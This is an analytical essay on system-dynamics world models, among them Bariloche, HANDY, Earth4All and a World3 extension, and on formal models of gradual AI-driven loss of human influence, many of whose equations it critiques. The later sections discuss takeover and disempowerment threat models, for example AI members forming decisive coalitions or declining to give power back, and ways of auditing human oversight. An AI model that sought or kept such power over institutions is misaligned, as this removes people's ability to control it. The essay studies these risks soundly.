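A team at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina, led by the geologist Amílcar Herrera, objected to asking whether a catastrophe was coming, because hunger and poverty were already one for much of humanity. The team wanted to know how to end them. One of the team's mathematicians, Hugo Scolnik, later reviewed World3's sensitivity to small changes.

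Cassen and Cointe describe the model in the team's report, *Catastrophe or New Society?* (1976). The model assumed that the Third World could meet its needs without breaching environmental limits. It then searched for the way to run each region's economy that would maximize life expectancy while meeting needs for food, education and urban development. The team concluded that poor countries could meet these needs if they cut wasteful consumption and distributed basic goods equally, so the obstacles were political.

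This result depends heavily on equal distribution. Suppose each person needs $500 a year, average income is $500, and the poorest fifth receive 5% of all income, or $125 each. Equal shares would meet everyone's needs immediately. If the shares stay as they are, average income has to quadruple before the poorest fifth have enough, which takes 70 years at 2% growth.

The Bariloche model contains no landowners, parties or governments that might resist redistribution. It calculates what a perfect planner could achieve, whereas World3 calculates what happens if people follow certain rules. Because the Bariloche model assumes a perfect planner and no physical limits, politics is almost the only remaining obstacle to meeting people's needs, though a run without technical progress also made this much harder for poor regions.

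### Elites and commoners in HANDY

HANDY, short for Human And Nature DYnamics, is a much smaller model that puts class at the centre. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, adapted it from equations for predators and prey, with people as the predators and nature as the prey. It has four stocks:

change in commoners per year = (birth rate − death rate) × commoners

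change in elites per year = (birth rate − death rate) × elites

change in nature per year = γ × nature × (λ − nature) − δ × commoners × nature

change in wealth per year = δ × commoners × nature − consumption by both classes

Nature regrows at a speed set by γ, up to a maximum of λ. Only commoners work, and δ is how much of nature each of them turns into wealth. A commoner consumes a subsistence wage, and an elite consumes κ times as much. When wealth runs low, consumption falls by the same proportion for both classes. The birth rate is normally 3% for everyone, while the death rate depends on consumption:

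death rate = 1% + 6% × shortfall below subsistence

Someone with enough to live on faces a death rate of 1%, and someone with nothing faces 7%.

Motesharrei and colleagues first varied δ in a society without elites. The optimum is the value that supports the most people:

| Depletion per worker (optimum = 1) | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Population levels off smoothly |
| 2.5 | Population overshoots, oscillates and settles at a lower level |
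| 4 | Collapse and recovery repeat indefinitely |
| 5.5 | Population, nature and wealth all collapse for good |

Motesharrei and colleagues then returned to the optimum, set κ to 100 and added elites, 0.001 for every 100 commoners. For about 500 years, the run matched the one without elites. Then the elites used up the wealth, the commoners starved, and the elites died out after them, while nature recovered. They conclude that inequality alone can destroy a society that would otherwise be sustainable, and they compare this run with the Maya collapse, though they did not fit the model to any historical case.

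#### Why inequality destroys the society

The death-rate equation explains this collapse. The number of commoners is constant when their death rate is 3%, which happens when they live on two-thirds of subsistence. Each elite then consumes 67 times subsistence and has a death rate of 1%, so the number of elites grows by 2% a year. At the optimum depletion rate, commoners can no longer support both classes once there is one elite for every 100 commoners. Starting from 0.001 elites, 2% annual growth takes about 680 years to produce that many, which is why the problem goes unseen for so long.

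With equal birth rates, the model has a steady state that includes elites only if elites and commoners consume exactly the same amount per person (κ = 1). If elites consumed only 10% more than commoners, their number would grow by 0.4% a year while the number of commoners stayed constant. This result depends on the assumptions that elites keep multiplying, never become commoners and never have to accept a smaller share. Motesharrei and colleagues acknowledged that holding κ constant is a limitation and planned to let other parts of the model determine it.

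They also present a run with κ at 10 that reaches a steady state, and take it as evidence that unequal societies can survive by limiting inequality and population growth. But to get this result, they lowered the elites' birth rate to 2% and raised the commoners' to 6.5%. In the steady state, commoners live on a twelfth of subsistence and die at a rate of 6.5% a year, close to the maximum death rate in a famine. The run shows a permanent famine in which births replace the dead, so it is poor evidence that slower population growth would save an unequal society.

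#### How sensitive the results are

The original HANDY study showed both classes dying out only in simulations. Akhavan and Yorke (2019), in *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies*, looked for parameter values for which they could prove this outcome. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) reports Tonnelier's finding that a sustainable steady state and endless cycles can exist in the same model, so starting conditions as well as parameters can decide how a run ends.

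Sendera (2019), in *Data adaptation in HANDY economy-ideology model*, tested how well data constrain the model. He generated artificial data with HANDY itself, so he knew that his equations were exactly right, which nobody can know for a real society. He then fitted the model to years 150 to 300, searching only within 10% of the true parameter values. In one set of tests, the error was 2.5 times the fitting error over the following 150 years and 24 times the fitting error over the preceding 150 years, when the run was more turbulent.

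### Trust and tension in Earth4All

Earth4All is the model behind *Earth for All* (2022), a Club of Rome book co-written by Jørgen Randers, a member of the original World3 team. It compares two scenarios from 1980 to 2100. In "Too Little Too Late", current policies continue, inequality grows and social tension rises. In "Giant Leap", wellbeing improves as governments act on poverty, inequality, women's empowerment, food and energy.

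The model calculates an index of average wellbeing from disposable income, public spending, inequality, global warming and the recent rate of progress. If wellbeing improves too slowly, social tension rises. Inequality reduces social trust, and public spending increases it. High tension and low trust both lengthen the delay before reforms take effect. Slower reform can slow progress and raise tension further, creating a reinforcing loop.

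Ragnarsdóttir, Sverdrup and two colleagues (2024) sent the Club of Rome a scathing technical review, *Earth4All system dynamics model (E4A) and Earth for All book (EarthforAll)*. They advised the club to take Earth4All off its websites and withdraw every paper based on it. Harald Sverdrup has developed a competing world model, but anyone who downloads Earth4All can check many of the review's claims.

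#### More workers than people of working age

According to the review, the model has more people in work than people of working age after 2040. If so, its labour market is inconsistent with its population.

However, the reviewers' graph counts people aged 20 to 60, while the model's labour force runs from 20 to pension age. If there were equally many people of every age and 80% of those between 20 and pension age worked, employment would exceed the number of people aged 20 to 60 once the pension age passed 70. The employment and population figures therefore contradict each other only if the model's pension age is too low to explain the gap.

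The criticism of the ageing equations is stronger. Nobody in Earth4All dies before 60. People leave an age group a fixed time after they enter it, and the size of the group has no effect on how many leave. When the reviewers ran the model past 2100, the number of people aged 20 to 40 fell several hundred million below zero. The modellers did not design Earth4All to run that long, but an age group in World3 can't become negative at any date, because the number of people who leave depends on how many are in the group.

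#### Outcomes chosen in advance

Ragnarsdóttir and colleagues also object that preset functions determine nearly all of the outcomes, including inequality. They say the modellers choose a value for 1980 and another for 2100, and a smooth curve connects the two whatever happens elsewhere in the model.

Modellers can reasonably set policies in advance, as the World3 team did in deciding when its simulated world would adopt pollution control. But if they choose both how far inequality falls and how much trust depends on inequality, the resulting rise in trust follows from those two choices and can't be evidence that the policies would work.

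The reviewers also want wellbeing and trust to be stocks, so that the model properly tracks what adds to them and what drains them. Trust would then depend on its past level, which is realistic because people do not forget a betrayal at once. But trust would lack a check that applies to population, where everyone who leaves one age group must be counted in the next or among the dead, because trust can disappear without going anywhere else.

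### Three income groups in World3

*Intégration d'une dimension sociale dans World3* (Kessous, 2026), a master's thesis from Montreal, added social groups to World3 itself. It divided the population into people living on less than $6.85 a day, between $6.85 and $50, and more than $50. Because no data link these incomes to the use of industrial goods, it estimated each group's consumption from its share of carbon emissions. The resulting consumption weights, relative to an average of 1, are 0.223 for the poor, 1.01 for the middle group and 4.8 for the rich.

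Multiplying each group's share of the population by its weight and adding the results gives an index of pressure on industry, which he scaled to equal 1 until 2023. The index then changes investment:

added investment = 0.2 × industrial output × (index − 1)

He chose in advance how the groups would grow or shrink. The rich expand in one scenario, almost everyone becomes poor in another, and the middle group takes over in the third. In the growth equation for industrial capital, output is about 32% of capital while resources are cheap, so the added term has a very large effect:

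| Scenario | Index | Growth of industrial capital per year |
|---|---|---|
| No added investment | 1 | 2.4% |
| Enrichment | about 2 by 2090 | 8.7% |
| Middle class | about 1.08 from 2050 | 2.9% |
| Impoverishment | about 0.4 by 2100 | −1.4% |

(The growth rates assume that industry reinvests 30% of its output, as in the two-stock economy. Kessous also switches the added investment off when output per person reaches certain levels.)

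With standard resources, the groups make no difference, because industry collapses in 2021, just as the scenarios begin to diverge. With doubled resources, enrichment produces about 2.5 times as much pollution as the middle-class scenario, and population falls below 2 billion. Impoverishment leaves about 3.5 billion people and more resources, but the lowest welfare. Enrichment is the best of the three only with comprehensive technology, which removes most of the physical limits.

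These results mostly repeat Thissen's finding from the 1970s that faster industrial growth brings an earlier decline. They show little about inequality. The weights give an index of 1.00 before scaling if half the world is poor, 40% is in the middle and 10% is rich, and 1.01 if everyone is in the middle group. A very unequal world and a fairly equal one therefore put almost the same pressure on industry. The scenarios differ because the average person becomes richer or poorer.

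The main flaw, which Kessous acknowledges, is that the added investment is not taken from any other use of output. The model therefore creates or destroys capital without cause, by as much as 10% of all industrial capital in extreme runs. World3's original rule that the four shares of output add up to 100% would have prevented this. Kessous also tried a scenario of planned frugality, in which people consume little but still have good food, health care and education. It was stable, but he had forced those three to stay high, and he describes the scenario as only illustrative.

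### Political values in the original scenarios

According to *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), leaving society out of a model is also a political choice. The paper examines twelve World3 scenarios and argues that they rank possible interventions, with collapse avoided only when the whole world stabilizes population, capital and pollution together. Because World3 leaves out ownership and power differences between countries, it presents ecological limits as a management problem that everyone supposedly shares.

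The claim about the scenarios is slightly too strong, since comprehensive technology avoids a collapse in World3-03 without any limit on births or investment. But the point about coordination doesn't depend on the choice of scenarios. World3 has only one region, so every policy in it is automatically worldwide. It can't show that countries have to act together, because it can't simulate what happens if they don't.

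The stabilized world in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) had an average income about half that of the United States at the time. Americans could have given up half their income to reach that average, or kept their income while others stayed well below it. These are very different political programmes, but the same World3 run represents both because the model uses global averages.

### Why social assumptions carry more of the result

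Modellers have a good chance of discovering mistakes in their numbers of people or machines. Earth4All's reviewers could question its employment figures without a theory of the labour market, by counting the people. Kessous could see that capital in his model appeared without a source. Censuses and company accounts provide a second check from outside the model.

Social variables differ in how far such checks apply. Income shares have to add up to 100%, and statisticians estimate them, though imperfectly. Social tension has neither safeguard. If it rises by ten points, nothing else has to fall by ten, and no agreed unit exists in which to measure it. (Human influence over institutions, which models of AI-driven disempowerment have to represent, has no agreed unit either.)

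This matters most in reinforcing loops. Suppose a crisis raises tension by 10 points, and each point delays reform enough to add g further points in the next round. The total rise is:

10 + 10g + 10g² + … = 10 ÷ (1 − g), as long as g is below 1

| Value of g | Total rise in tension |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 points |
| 0.8 | 50 points |
| 0.9 | 100 points |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The modelled society settles down after a crisis if the modeller chooses 0.8, but falls apart if the modeller chooses 1.1. World3's growth equation is almost as sensitive to the values chosen, but seventy years of industrial history rule out many of them. There is no comparable record of social tension, so there is little evidence to rule out either 0.8 or 1.1.

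## Current models of AI-driven loss of human influence

In early 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. People now influence these systems openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because the systems need them. In their view, AI could weaken both kinds of influence:

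| System | Why it depends on people now | How AI could weaken this |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what they want | AI does the work, so people earn less and firms have less reason to serve them |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate | Governments tax AI profits and automate administration and security |
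| Culture | People create ideas and choose which ones to pass on | AI creates much of the culture and affects which of it spreads |

In system dynamics terms, these ties are balancing loops. A government that mistreats its workers risks strikes, which cost it revenue and push it to treat them better. Suppose it gets 80% of its revenue from taxing workers. A strike by a tenth of them costs it 8% of its revenue. If taxes on AI profits reduce the workers' share to 10%, the same strike costs only 1%. *Position*, the version for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes this point about taxes and representation.

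Loss of human influence in one system could spread to others. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying, and a government that depends on those companies has less reason to restrain them. AI-generated media could persuade people that these changes are normal. People can usually use one system to correct another, for instance by passing laws against a harmful industry, but this stops working if lawmakers also no longer depend on voters.

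Kulveit and colleagues make this argument in words, without rates or starting values. It identifies feedback loops worth watching, but it can't show whether the losses would take ten years or two hundred, or whether they would level off partway.

Whether this is a separate risk is also disputed. The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that the known versions depend on misaligned AI, leave power with a few people instead of taking it from everyone, or are less plausible than a coup or a power-seeking AI. A model with a single stock called "human influence" would hide the difference between a few people holding power and everyone losing it. If a thousand people gained all the influence that everyone else lost, the total would not change. World3's averages similarly hide the difference between a rich region and a starving one.

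### Results that follow from the input

Guliyeva and colleagues connected AI to World3 itself, but only to its physical side. They added pollution from data centres to World3-03, calculated as a share of industrial output multiplied by factors for carbon and electronic waste, and left everything else as in the standard run. Compared with that run, persistent pollution peaked later and 4% higher, and was 45% higher in 2100.

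They had expected more pollution, and they say the result confirms their hypothesis. But they had added an inflow to the pollution stock and left the other equations alone, so the stock was almost bound to rise. The exercise shows that a user can add a new source of pollution to World3-03, but it is not evidence that data centres pollute. Only the size of the effect could have been informative, and that depends on estimates that Guliyeva and colleagues say can differ by a factor of ten. Some of the pollution may also be counted twice, because World3 already includes pollution from industry, and data centres are part of industry.

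*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) has the same problem in a model of human influence. It defines people's economic power as their share of all labour income. It then assumes that wages fall exponentially as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, supplies more of the labour:

human wage = starting wage × e^(−λ × AGI's share of labour)

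Here λ sets how fast wages fall. The paper concludes that human economic power collapses completely once AGI does all the work. People then have no labour income whatever the value of λ, so this conclusion follows from the definition of economic power alone. By the same definition, a retired person living on dividends or a state pension has no economic power. The definition leaves out one of the main questions, which is whether people could keep their influence through ownership or transfers.

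### A stock of capacity that can only shrink

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) comes closer to a stock-and-flow model. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, less visible risks. In Sahoo's account, AI systems amplify outrage, and institutions rushing from crisis to crisis hand more decisions to AI because it is faster. Officials then get less practice at making decisions, which leads to still more delegation.

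The stock is human decision-making capacity, C, the ability of institutions to contest and change what AI recommends. It follows this rule:

next year's C = this year's C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI. It rises as AI amplifies outrage more and as C falls, but Sahoo gives no formula for D. If AI makes all the decisions and human capacity goes unused, C falls by 17% a year and halves in less than four years.

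Sahoo reports that capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Registers where people can challenge AI decisions, and rules that reserve attention for important problems, delay this to about 25 years. Separately protected budgets for long-term work delay it to about 38 years. A full redesign of institutions, which also requires human deliberation on major decisions, allows capacity to recover.

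The published equation can't produce that last result, because every term in it either reduces capacity or leaves it unchanged. Capacity shrinks towards zero from any starting level as long as institutions keep delegating some of their decisions, although Sahoo says that institutions starting with high capacity can keep delegation under control. The point of no return has no effect in the equation, since capacity can't recover above or below it. Sahoo attributes irreversibility to rebuilding expertise having to compete for money with efficient AI systems, but the equation doesn't include this competition.

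#### Where the 8% and 9% come from

Nobody has measured human capacity to contest AI recommendations, so Sahoo takes the two rates from research on other kinds of loss. The figures for the effect of delegation include a loss of about 8% a year when Britain privatized prisons, 5–15% per task cycle when manufacturers outsourced work, and 10–15% a month in people's ability to correct an AI they relied on.

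These figures have different units, and Sahoo converts between them incorrectly. A loss of 10% a month compounds to 72% a year, yet Sahoo uses the monthly figures to support a yearly rate of 10–15%. The rate for disuse rests partly on a similar conversion. For skill losses of 10–20% a month, Sahoo cites a 2009 paper by Lewandowsky and colleagues, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*.

Sahoo also compares the model with US federal budgets. By Sahoo's classification, inflation-adjusted spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the financial crisis ended. Sahoo describes this as a fall from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which is impossible because the government spent trillions of dollars in both years. The percentages make sense only as shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even then, the budget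 figures could at most show that emergencies crowd out prevention. They don't measure expertise, and AGI was not making the government's decisions during this period.

#### The sensitivity test

Sahoo varied the two rates together in three cases and found that the timing changed but the endpoint did not. Sahoo takes this as evidence that the point of no return is not an artefact of the parameters. But a stock that can only shrink will eventually pass any threshold above zero, so any choice of rates would have led to the same endpoint. World3's resource stock can also only shrink.

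Real institutions recruit and train people. A government that has lost its analysts can offer higher salaries, and universities produce new graduates every year. Suppose that this restores a tenth of the missing capacity each year, a figure chosen only for illustration. Even if AI makes every decision and human capacity goes unused, capacity then levels off where gains equal losses, at 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + yearly loss):

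| Yearly loss | Sahoo's time to the point of no return | Final capacity with renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40–50 years | 67% |
| 17% | 15–20 years | 37% |
| 30% | 8–12 years | 25% |

If the point of no return were at 30% of full capacity, only the fastest case would now reach it. The rates now determine the endpoint as well as the date, so it matters much more that they are guesses. Renewal would be weaker if AI also did the training badly or students stopped applying, but Sahoo could have made that argument only with a renewal term in the equation.

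### Models in which people can relearn

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, do include learning. Their model has two stocks, human capability H and delegation D, which both run from 0 to 1:

change in H = α × (H + 0.01) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D

In one model, people learn from the tasks they still do themselves and forget in proportion to what they delegate. They delegate more when AI is more capable than they are, and social pressure speeds this up. In simulations with many agents, people keep more than 80% of their capability as long as AI's capability is below 80% of an expert's. When AI reaches 90% of an expert's capability, people keep 16% of theirs. The drop is steepest when AI is at about 85%.

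This threshold depends on the random disturbances and settings used in the simulation. In the equations alone, a society with full capability and no delegation remains stable until AI reaches 1. The lower figure appears when random disturbances push some simulated people into dependence, and it ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the settings.

Recovery is slow because the model multiplies learning by existing capability, so someone with almost no skill learns almost nothing, even after the AI is gone. If learning depended only on how much was left to learn, getting from zero to half of full capability would take about 15% as long. Park and colleagues cite research on skills to support making learning depend on existing capability, but a whole society might relearn faster than one person if it kept its books and a few good teachers.

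#### What the data can support

Park and colleagues, unlike Sahoo, fitted their model to data. They chose the forgetting rate β separately for education, medicine, navigation and aviation. They acknowledge that each fit was bound to succeed because it used a single observed decline. For aviation, 38% of pilots had failed a test of situational awareness, and Park and colleagues treated this as a 38% loss of capability.

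The main test uses 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, the international school assessment, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model explains 94.6% of the variation with three parameters, but most of the variation is between countries. Finland scored about 180 points more than Indonesia in 2003, while the average for rich countries fell by only 28 points over the next two decades. The model should be compared with a null model in which every country keeps its 2003 score, which might do nearly as well.

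The fit is also too loose to support their policy advice. They recommend that people do 20% of tasks without AI, which in their simulations preserves 92% more capability than the baseline. With the fitted β of 0.004, the learning rate α decides whether a 20% rule works in the equation above:

| Learning rate α | Where it lies in the fit | Capability people eventually keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | Bottom of the 95% interval | 1% |
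| 0.013 | Best estimate | 4% |
| 0.038 | Top of the 95% interval | 59% |

At the best estimate, increasing the requirement from 20% to 40% of tasks would raise capability from 4% to 55%. Although the particular number doesn't hold, the general advice to keep practising still does.

#### A threshold that the equations do not contain

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) model human cognition, data quality and the capability of AI models in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*. In their model, people who rely on AI think less and produce worse data, and AI companies then train worse models on that data. Wu and colleagues report that beyond a critical level of reliance, the system switches from joint improvement to decline.

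Their equation for human cognition is:

change in H = a(1 − u) − b × u × H + outside support

Here u is reliance on AI, which the researchers set by hand. The capability of AI models does not appear in this equation, so it has no effect on people and the supposed feedback loop is open. For any reliance above zero, the three equations have exactly one steady state, and it is always stable. If a equals b and there is no outside support, cognition settles at (1 − u)/u, which is 4 when u is 0.2, 1 when u is 0.5 and 0.25 when u is 0.8. Cognition therefore declines smoothly as reliance rises, with no tipping point. Wu and colleagues located their threshold where a curve of this kind changes most sharply. They say that the model is conceptual and that they have not validated it.

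#### Choosing how much to learn

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI can weaken people's incentive to learn. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. When AI gives people good answers about their own situations, they put less effort into learning. That effort also adds to the shared knowledge, so when people learn less, the shared knowledge starts to erode.

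Each person who relies on the AI benefits, while the loss falls mostly on others, so the community can end up worse off even if everyone acts sensibly. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can help on balance, but very accurate AI does net harm, and there is a tipping point in the stock of general knowledge. This conclusion is less built into the model's assumptions than Sahoo's, because learning responds to incentives and the model can produce a benefit as well as a loss. Whether AI helps or harms in the model still depends on how much of the shared knowledge comes from individual learning and how much from research institutes, libraries or AI itself.

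*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies a similar idea to experts who check AI's work. Automation removes the junior jobs in which people used to become experts, and the experts' corrections become training data for the AI systems that replace them. The paper does not conclude that collapse is inevitable, and it proposes realistic simulations in which beginners could practise. These would add a balancing loop of the kind missing from Sahoo's equation.

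Other models can produce either improvement or decline. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) allows AI to raise or lower people's reasoning ability and stored knowledge, and sets out the conditions for each result. In *The Division of Understanding* (2026), AI's effect on democracy depends on whether it replaces narrow specialists or the coordinators who combine their work. Such models can still be wrong, but a researcher who finds a decline in one learns something about the conditions for decline.

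### Counting coalitions instead of simulating

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the research organization RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, and doesn't use rates. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose this power when any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

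A committee of five that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, one for each possible group of three. Replacing its human members with AI changes who is in them:

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Replacing one person with an AI removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, although people still have four of the five votes. With three AI members, AI can decide without any human support. These results follow from the committee's rules and membership, without guessing a rate of decay. The count does not show whether the AI members would vote together or follow instructions from the people who installed them.

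Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways for people to lose influence. People can lose their place in decisions, AI can gain a place, or AI can control which options people see. The last is the hardest to detect. If AI picks three of 200 job applicants and five people choose among the three, all ten coalitions consist only of people, but AI has made most of the decision.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. These are measurable, but not always easy to interpret. If the override rate drops from 20% to 5%, people may have stopped checking, or the AI may have improved. An auditor could tell the difference by inserting known errors into the recommendations and counting how many of those errors people catch.

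In the RAND model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. People can still have control in that state. If the five-person committee required unanimity, all five together would be its only decisive coalition, and each person would have a veto. Whether people have lost control therefore depends on who belongs to the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

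The end state also does not show by itself that the loss is permanent. Boudreaux argues for permanence verbally, on the grounds that the AI systems might not give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions would be expensive. Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether organizations could restore human decision-making. Such tests would give people who build models like Sahoo's some of the data they lack on recovery.

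### Progress without interruption or resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing while society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both include only feedback that makes the risks worse.

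His alternative starts from how people interpret what is happening to them. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or their vote may organize against it before it does either. Jedlička calls a social rupture caused by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity". He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and some people to become attached to it while others rebel, so the path could split or reverse.

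Marie Jahoda of the Sussex group made much the same complaint about World3. The complaint is a good objection to Sahoo's equation, in which no amount of lost capacity causes anyone to resist. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who largely discuss the balancing loops that protect people now and why AI might weaken them. *Position* also warns that AI could help governments shape culture and behaviour, making it harder for people to organize.

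Adding resistance would not necessarily reverse the result. A strike has little effect on an employer who no longer needs the workers, so people would have to resist while they still had something to withhold. Conflict can also speed up the spread of AI, as Jedlička's account of military competition between the United States and China suggests. A model needs to represent how soon people react and how much power they have left by then. Nobody has good numbers for either, as was also true of social tension in Earth4All.

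### How quickly a driving input can change

All of these models need an assumption about how capable AI is or how much people use it. *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact* presents Moosavihaghighi's 2025 model of the US economy, which is built around competition from DeepSeek, a single Chinese AI model, and projects unemployment of up to 6.5%. Official statistics measure unemployment, but an input tied to one product can quickly become outdated.

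Park and colleagues estimated AI's capability by comparing it with human experts on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. By this measure, GPT-4 had already passed their threshold of 0.85 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. In their simulations, humans lose nearly all of their capability at that level.

A test based on paid work gave a much lower score. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. A modeller could have defended setting AI's capability that year at either 0.96 or 0.025.

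Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold. Over the same period, industrial capital in the two-stock version of World3, growing at 2.4% a year, would have risen by less than 3%.

Two scores can't determine the shape of the curve between or beyond them. These three paths all pass through both:

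| Assumed path | Time from November 2026 until the score reaches 90% |
|---|---|
| The score keeps doubling at the same rate | about 4 months |
| An S-shaped curve, with the odds of success growing at a constant rate | about 10 months |
| The score gains the same number of points each month | about 16 months |

Progress could also stall, which would make all of these dates wrong. Even a perfect forecast of the score would not show how much work companies would give to AI, or how much influence people would lose as a result.

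## A small model of human influence, tested as World3 was

Researchers spent years testing World3. A reader can run the same kinds of test on a model with a single stock using pencil and paper, which makes it easier to see what each test can reveal. The model here describes human influence and is only an illustration. Nobody has measured its rates, and its dates are not forecasts.

### One stock and two flows

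Let 1 stand for the influence people had over an institution before AI, and 0 for none. People have some influence over each of three institutions: the economy, the state and culture. For the economy, the yearly change is:

change in economy = −a × economy + b × average of state and culture × (1 − economy)

The first term is the economic influence people lose as AI takes over their role. If a is 0.03, they lose 3% of their remaining economic influence each year. The second term is restoration. People use their influence over the other two institutions to win back what they have lost, for example when voters pass a law that requires companies to consult their staff. Restoration is larger when people have more influence over those institutions, and it is zero when they have lost no economic influence.

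The state and culture follow the same rule. If all three start equal and have the same rates, they stay equal, and one equation describes them all:

dx/dt = −ax + bx(1 − x)

Here x is human influence and dx/dt is its change per year. With a = 0.03, b = 0.05 and yearly steps starting from x = 1, people lose 0.03 in the first year and restore nothing. In the second, they lose 0.029 and restore 0.05 × 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.001. Restoration catches up with the loss as influence falls.

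Influence stops changing when the two flows are equal:

ax = bx(1 − x)

This is true if x = 0. Otherwise, dividing by x gives x = 1 − a/b. If b is larger than a, influence settles at 1 − a/b, because even a tiny remaining amount would grow. If a is at least as large as b, influence falls to zero. With a = 0.03 and b = 0.05, it settles at 0.40. So the equation allows both partial and complete loss, unlike some published AI models, in which human capacity can only shrink.

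Keeping the three institutions equal hides how a loss of human influence in one can reduce it in the others. If the loss rate doubles to 0.06 in the economy alone, human influence over the economy settles at 0.19. Influence over the state and culture settles at 0.28 instead of 0.40, even though their own loss rates are unchanged.

### Changing the numbers

An unfavourable 10% change in each parameter raises a to 0.033 and lowers b to 0.045. Influence then settles at 1 − 0.033/0.045, or about 0.27, a third lower than before. As in World3's growth equation, the result is a difference between two larger numbers.

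Influence still levels off above zero, so the behaviour mode does not change. Errors of 10% in three parameters were enough to remove World3's population collapse by 2100, but in this model both rates have to be wrong by 25% before influence falls to zero.

Most of the effect also comes late. After 10 years, influence is 0.79 with the original rates and 0.76 with the changed ones. After 100 years, it is 0.44 and 0.34. As with Nordhaus's threshold, the outcome differs on either side of a = b, but the difference develops slowly. With both rates at 0.05, people still have 0.17 of their influence after a century.

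### Adding one flow

With a and b both at 0.05, the equation reduces to dx/dt = −0.05x², and influence eventually falls to zero. Now add a restoring flow, c(1 − x), that does not depend on how much influence people still have. If c is 0.005, influence settles where:

0.05x² = 0.005(1 − x)

The solution is about 0.27, which happens to match the result of the parameter test. But here the model ends in a partial loss of influence instead of a complete one. Even a flow a tenth as large would keep influence at about 0.10.

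Enforceable legal rights could work this way, because a court that has to hear anyone's complaint also hears people who have lost their jobs and have no access to politicians. Scheduled elections in which every vote counts equally are another example.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way of restoring it. In the equation, this means x and c are both zero. As long as c is 0.005, influence starts to recover even from zero.

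But the added flow might erode. Judges and officials have to enforce rights, and lawmakers have to leave them in place. People would have less power to insist on either if governments no longer depended on them. If rights work only in proportion to the influence people still have, the added flow is cx(1 − x), which has the same form as the original restoring flow and raises b from 0.05 to 0.055. Influence then settles at 0.09. If c instead shrank by a fixed percentage each year, influence would fall to zero again.

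These are not the only plausible structures. Losing some influence might make the rest easier to take, or AI might take over routine decisions first and leave people the ones that are hardest to automate. In all five versions below, a and b are 0.05, c is 0.005 where it appears, and influence starts at 1 and initially falls at a rate of 0.05 a year:

| Assumption | dx/dt | Year 10 | Year 100 | Eventually |
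|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss makes the next one easier | −ax(2 − x) + bx(1 − x) | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Original | −ax + bx(1 − x) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Rights that depend on influence | −ax + bx(1 − x) + cx(1 − x) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Independent rights | −ax + bx(1 − x) + c(1 − x) | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| The last influence is hardest to take | −ax² + bx(1 − x) | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The final level ranges from nothing to half, with the same a and b throughout.

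Lade and Niiranen (2017), in *Generalized modeling of empirical social-ecological systems*, describe a method for working out whether a steady state is stable without choosing exact equations. The modeller writes down which flows exist and determines stability from how strongly each flow responds to a small change. Lade and Niiranen used the method to study the boom and collapse of the Baltic cod fishery, including how fishers make decisions.

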